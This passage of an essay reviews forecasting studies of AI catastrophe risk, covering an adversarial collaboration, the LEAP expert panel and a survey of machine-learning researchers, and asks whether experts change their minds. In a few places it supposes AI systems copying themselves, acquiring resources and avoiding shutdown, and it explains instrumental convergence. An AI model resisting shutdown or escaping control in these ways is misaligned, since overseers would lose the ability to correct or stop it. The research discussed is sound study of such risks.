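Much of that fall had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six said they had become less worried because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because of "a public statement by most of the leading figures", presumably the extinction statement of May 2023. Only one of the six cited a reason closer to the substance of the debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after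 humans arrived.

Bengio became far more alarmed that same spring. He was responding to what GPT-4 could do, whereas these participants were responding to how people reacted to it. A contributor who took both into account could have ended up about as alarmed as before.

The sceptics understood the case they rejected. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. But the sample was only 22 people, and the organisers picked them because they disagreed so strongly. People with more moderate views may change their minds more easily.

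### What would bring the two sides together?

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. Participants considered about 250 ideas. The best question for narrowing the gap was whether the evaluation group METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if testers found this, and the concerned group would worry less if years went by without such a finding.

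Even so, the answer would probably leave the two sides far apart. The typical pair of opponents differed by 22.7 percentage points and expected to differ by about 21.5 once they knew the answer.

The paper illustrates a crux with someone who puts the risk at 1% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If the event happens, their estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 0.41%. The weighted average of the two is still 1%, because people shouldn't expect new evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average. For at least half of the participants in each group, the best question was about this informative. A sceptic's estimate could therefore more than triple and still be far below a 20% risk.

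The two groups also differed in which developments would most change their minds. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about research on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or AI systems actually seeking power. Progress on many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects were poor cruxes for both groups, though much of the public argument is about them. A strong crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was mainly because a respected colleague's change of mind would suggest new evidence.

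The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Over the next thousand years, the median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The median sceptic gave 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

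The sceptics' low figure for 2100 doesn't mean they thought AI harmless. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Bengio has said much the same about a 1% chance of catastrophe, so he is close to some of the sceptics on precaution, although his estimate of the probability is very different from theirs.

Part of the remaining gap came from beliefs that aren't about AI. The sceptics assumed at the outset that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out when a more intelligent one arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. These beliefs are close to what Sabatier calls core beliefs.

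One reader of the Institute's summary of the study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, doubted that this was a real difference in worldview. The reader wrote that it may be special pleading if the concerned group trusts long arguments only about AI. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue from theory, because there can be no past example of one. The study covered only AI, so it can't settle the point.

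### Asking the same experts again

Most surveys of AI researchers question a new group each time, so a later average may differ only because different people answered. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds of LEAP, a panel that avoids this problem by questioning the same people every month for at least three years. In those rounds, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. LEAP also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and there are prizes for accuracy.

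Two of the paper's co-authors, Arvind Narayanan and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich, contributed to the Report, Tramèr to the 2025 edition, but they don't necessarily answer the surveys. Murphy and colleagues describe the forecasters by field and employer, which isn't enough to identify the Report's contributors. Some overlap is likely, because the organisers invited everyone on TIME magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the 100 most influential people in AI. The 2023 list included Bengio and Hinton. Twelve people from the two lists joined.

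The first repeated question was about AI's overall importance. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists placed AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who responded both times:

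| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The experts moved up by an average of a fifth of a level in about nine months, and the superforecasters, who started lower, moved up by almost twice as much. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% (roughly 40 people) went up by more than a level, and 11% (roughly 29) went down by more than a level. Most of these larger moves cancelled out in the average.

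Some of the movement was probably noise. A person who answers the same question nine months later may give a different number just because they have forgotten the first one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that questioning one panel repeatedly may help separate this noise from real changes in belief, but two rounds aren't enough. The scale also measures importance rather than danger, so someone who moved from 7 to 9 may have become more worried about AI, more excited about it, or both.

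Some of the panel's forecasts are already out of date. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

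In the spring of 2026, the panel also forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Questions about catastrophe came in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030:

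| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The difference between these figures and the tournament's 12% isn't evidence that experts have become less worried, because the tournament's figure came from AI specialists, while the panel also includes economists and policy experts, and its estimates depend on a scenario. The panel's figures are a baseline, and the Institute would have to ask again to measure any change.

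The panel's figures suggest how a belief about the speed of AI progress can affect a belief about its danger. Suppose, for simplicity, that a contributor accepts those figures and thinks progress will be either slow or rapid. If they put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, their estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 is 3.6%. If they later raise that chance to 50%, their estimate of a catastrophe rises to 6%, even though their view of how AI could cause a disaster hasn't changed.

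This probably does not conflict with the finding that progress in many capabilities made a poor crux, because the panel's rapid scenario is far more extreme than a better test score, and Rosenberg and colleagues gave less weight to less likely events.

In June and July, panellists forecast AI's benefits. According to the Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The panel's estimates of both catastrophe and life expectancy are therefore higher under rapid progress, which fits Bengio's recently becoming more hopeful but no less alarmed.

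In the first round, panellists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Institute first published the averages as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. Comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show that it corrected the wording after readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. The panel was also unrepresentative in one respect. People sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that has done much to promote concern about extinction risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues adjusted for this and found that it made little difference.

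### Do sceptics simply not know the arguments?

Work on the Report might change contributors' minds by exposing them to arguments they hadn't met. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some support for this. The paper reports a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics and 9% safety researchers.

Among the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The 77% is best read as a view about what researchers should pay attention to, since it doesn't measure how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was.

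Instrumental convergence is the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and people who knew less about it were more likely to think AI risks are overstated. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

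Field concluded that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement, but his evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worried people may also learn the vocabulary because they are worried, and the few safety researchers in the sample, who were both knowledgeable and concerned, could account for some of the correlation by themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics provide a better test, and after a median of 80 hours' work they still put the risk at 0.12%.

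Field also ran a small experiment in which he gave each participant one of four short texts at random and asked for their opinions before and after reading it. One text was an excerpt by Stuart Russell, and another was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants found Russell's the most convincing, but none of the texts caused a statistically significant change in opinion. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The response rate was about 10%, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

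### What to expect of the contributors

On this evidence, nearly all the contributors have probably had to revise what they thought AI could do, since its abilities surprised forecasters of every kind. Most of their estimates of the risk of catastrophe have probably moved by a few percentage points at most, some up and others down. News from outside has probably changed those estimates more than the contributors' time together has.

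The public record fits this fairly well. Hinton, Yi Zeng and Narayanan mostly kept their views while they served, and Bengio's large change came before the Report existed. Large individual changes do happen, though, and a group's median can easily hide them. One concerned participant in the 2023 study halved their estimate within two months.

The comparison is imperfect because drafting a shared text differs from trading forecasts. Forecasters have to commit to a number and explain why it differs from other people's, while the Report's writers could leave disagreements unresolved by attributing views to "some experts". In that respect, participants in the forecasting studies were under more pressure to reconsider their beliefs than the Report's writers were, and their beliefs still changed very little.

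In other respects, the Report may have had more influence on its contributors' beliefs. Some contributors worked on it for two years, while the median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Writers had to read studies outside their specialism and judge whether they were sound. Many contributors had taken no public position on extinction and may have been more open to persuasion than people researchers recruited for their strong opinions.

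The contributors' names are also public, whereas the 2023 study identifies its participants only by aliases. A participant could abandon a position without outsiders knowing, but Russell or Narayanan would have to do so in front of readers who know what they said before. A well-known contributor who had moved as far as the typical concerned participant, from 25% to 20%, might see no reason to announce it.

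In addition, the repeated estimates cover existential catastrophe and AI's overall importance, whereas the strongest new evidence in the Report was about biological weapons and cyberattacks. A contributor could have become much more worried about either without changing their estimate of the risk of human extinction.
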